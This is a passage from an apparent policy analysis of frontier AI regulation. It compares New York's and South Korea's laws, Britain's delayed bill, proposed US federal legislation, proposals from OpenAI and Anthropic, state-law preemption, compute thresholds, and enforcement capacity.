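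New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The prohibition had been the closest provision in either state to the companies' Seoul promise not to release a model whose risks were too high, so the final law requires less on this point than the companies had promised.

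### South Korea's law and Britain's missing bill

The two governments behind the 2024 article took different approaches. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon. The act took effect in January 2026. *Two Roads to the Top* (Hong, 2026) describes South Korea as the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to enforce a comprehensive AI law.

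The act combines support for industry with regulation. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and adds duties for systems that affect matters such as health care or employment. Developers of the most powerful models must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for responding to accidents. These last duties apply only to models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's, are among the most advanced, and have a broad effect on people's lives or rights. Officials reportedly said at the launch that no existing model met all the criteria.

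The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year so that companies would have time to learn the rules. This grace period is reasonable for a small Korean firm that has never dealt with an AI regulator. For a leading American developer, a $20,000 fine would be trivial even after the grace period ends. The act makes safety a legal duty, but apart from the embarrassment of a formal order, the consequence for a breach is hardly stronger than it was under the voluntary commitments made in Seoul in 2024.

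Hong contrasts this with Japan, whose AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no strong sanctions and relies on companies to cooperate. In an index of AI policies that Hong discusses, Japan stayed in the top tier in 2026 while South Korea fell to the second, partly because Japan had signed the Council of Europe convention. The index mostly covers democratic values and human rights, so it is weak evidence of which country would handle a dangerous model better. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a country with a binding law has the stronger policy overall.

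Britain still has no frontier AI law. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech later that month, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in softer terms. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that one reason was to align with the Trump administration. By the summer of 2026 regulation was still only a possibility.

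If the Guardian was right, Britain held back a rule because a larger competitor didn't want one, which is the problem Sunak and Yoon had described. Together, Britain and South Korea have most of what a regulator needs. The British institute is among the most experienced government testers of AI, but it depends on developers for access, while South Korea has a legal duty backed by a tiny fine.

### What Congress might pass

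The United States has no federal law of this kind, but members of Congress have proposed several. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills reports that it would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, which could exceed California's maximum on the fifth day. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had earlier released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

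The companies have written proposals too. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of Trump's executive order on voluntary testing, says that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI wants Congress to turn the main parts of the state laws into national law, with yearly independent audits. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and federal agencies couldn't use unevaluated frontier models. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

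This is a notable concession from a company that has benefited from the voluntary system, though it is also in OpenAI's interest because one federal law would be easier to follow than many state ones. The test would have limited force because CAISI could recommend changes to a model but couldn't block its release. If CAISI didn't finish by a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

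Khan (2026) works through an example of this in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of OpenAI's text for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. If CAISI found that a model could help novices make a biological weapon and the developer disagreed, the developer would have to publish both the finding and its response. It could still release the model the next day, though it might be liable if someone later used the model in an attack. Khan thinks this combination of disclosure and liability is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because neither a published warning nor a lawsuit can undo one.

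The deadline creates a second weakness. If several companies submitted models in the same month, CAISI would be less likely to finish its tests in time, and the untested models could go on sale. Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead. There is a serious argument for OpenAI's design, since a single official who can stop any model could abuse that power or be too cautious. An extension with a firm end date, or a quick appeal to a court, would deal with much of that worry without making release automatic.

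Anthropic answered the question differently eight days later. According to Khan, it proposed a system modelled on American aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The bill it then circulated in Congress was more cautious. Politico published the bill on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web summarised it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators wouldn't need a licence. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

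A court order would at least force a developer to stop, which OpenAI's plan does not do. But an imminent catastrophe would be very difficult to prove before anyone had used the model, as Anthropic's own inconclusive tests of biological risk show. A rule that required the developer to show that a model was safe enough would place the burden of this uncertainty on the company instead of the public.

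### The fight over state laws

Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, although the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Attempts to override state AI laws go back to 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so states can keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stops them.

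The case for a single national law is reasonable, because the models are the same in every state and sending similar reports to several offices on different timetables doesn't make them safer. Khan objects that Congress could end the state laws on the day it passed a bill, while the federal replacement would depend on tests, definitions and qualified auditors that don't yet exist. For some years, the country might have neither the state laws nor a working federal one. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state law in force until its federal replacement was ready.

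### Rules that go out of date

Critics of binding rules can make a strong case against thresholds based on training operations. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each fragment of text and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per fragment, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 to build a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best public one, and a law that relied only on training operations would not have covered it.

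The European law addresses this by letting the Commission class a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities justify it. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to such a model, and the Commission can also change the threshold without a new act. California's law is less flexible because the legislature has to adopt any updates to the definitions, which a state department will recommend every year from 2027. The coverage of the Seoul commitments updates automatically, but only by dropping older models that may still be dangerous.

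Definitions can also take a long time to settle. Khan points to a 2022 American law that requires companies to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still hadn't decided which incidents count. "Critical safety incident" could cause a similar argument, and AI will change much more in four years than computer networks did. This is a good reason for legislators to put a provisional definition in the law and let a regulator refine it, but it doesn't justify preferring voluntary reporting, where each company uses its own definition.

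### The cost to small companies

A rule with fixed costs favours large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over more sales. Most small AI companies build low-risk products, and in the race model by Han and colleagues, restrictions can do more harm than good when the risk is low.

The frontier laws mostly leave such companies alone because training a model large enough to be covered is expensive. As a rough estimate, if one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run at California's threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs nearly $140 million. A company that can pay this can probably afford to write a framework. California also exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the framework duty, though they must still report incidents and publish some information about their models. However,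 this exemption means that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a very dangerous model without needing a framework.

Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so the same calculation gives about $14 million. The objection has more force here, because a well-funded start-up could spend that much and the cost will fall as chips improve. Khan describes audits and tests as a toll that a start-up pays when it enters the frontier tier, and notes that the effect depends on where legislators set the threshold and who pays. Governments could pay for a company's first evaluation, which would cost little compared with building the model.

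Conflicts between rules may be a bigger burden than any single rule. A developer that suffers a serious incident may have 15 days to report it in California, 72 hours in New York, and between two and 15 days under the European code, depending on the harm. The sensible response is to agree on one reporting form and one deadline, which the network of AI institutes could help with. Voluntary schemes have the same problem, since a company that signed the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima code and the White House Accord has three sets of promises to keep.

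### Too few experts

The EU began enforcement with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They have to keep up with developers that employ thousands of people and release new models every few months. The 60 outside experts on the scientific panel help, but most have other jobs. National authorities are also behind. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 members had told the Commission their contact point for market supervision. These delays matter less for frontier models, which the Commission supervises directly.

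The shortage is the most serious practical objection to binding rules, and money alone may not solve it. Khan estimates that the Obernolte-Trahan draft would give CAISI about $100 million a year. She thinks hiring would be a bigger problem than computing power, because people who can test frontier models can earn far more building them. Many would come from the companies they would evaluate and might hope to return, so the agency would need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

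Still, a small regulator can do a lot if the law makes companies produce the evidence. In August the AI Office sent questions to 30 companies, which had to answer truthfully or risk a fine, so it didn't have to test their models itself. Few companies need close attention, which also helps. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in America and suggests that government staff could assess them directly, which might be quicker and more independent than building a new industry of private auditors. The voluntary system needs the same scarce experts, and the six companies that signed the Accord are now looking for auditors among them.

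### Developers beyond the border

The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers around the world. A company with many European customers must either comply or give up that market, much as carmakers had to under California's standards.

Some companies do give up part of the European market. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer European users a model that could interpret images, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Europeans went without a useful product, and the rest of the world got no extra protection, since Meta released the model elsewhere. The AI Act also can't do much about a developer that never offers its models in Europe, even if one of those models could help someone attack a European city.

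The law is even harder to enforce on open-weight models. A Chinese developer that puts a model online for Europeans to download probably counts as offering it in the EU, even if it charges nothing. But if the developer has no office, bank account or paying customers there, the Commission would struggle to collect a fine. It could order the developer to withdraw the model, and websites in Europe would have to take it down, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.
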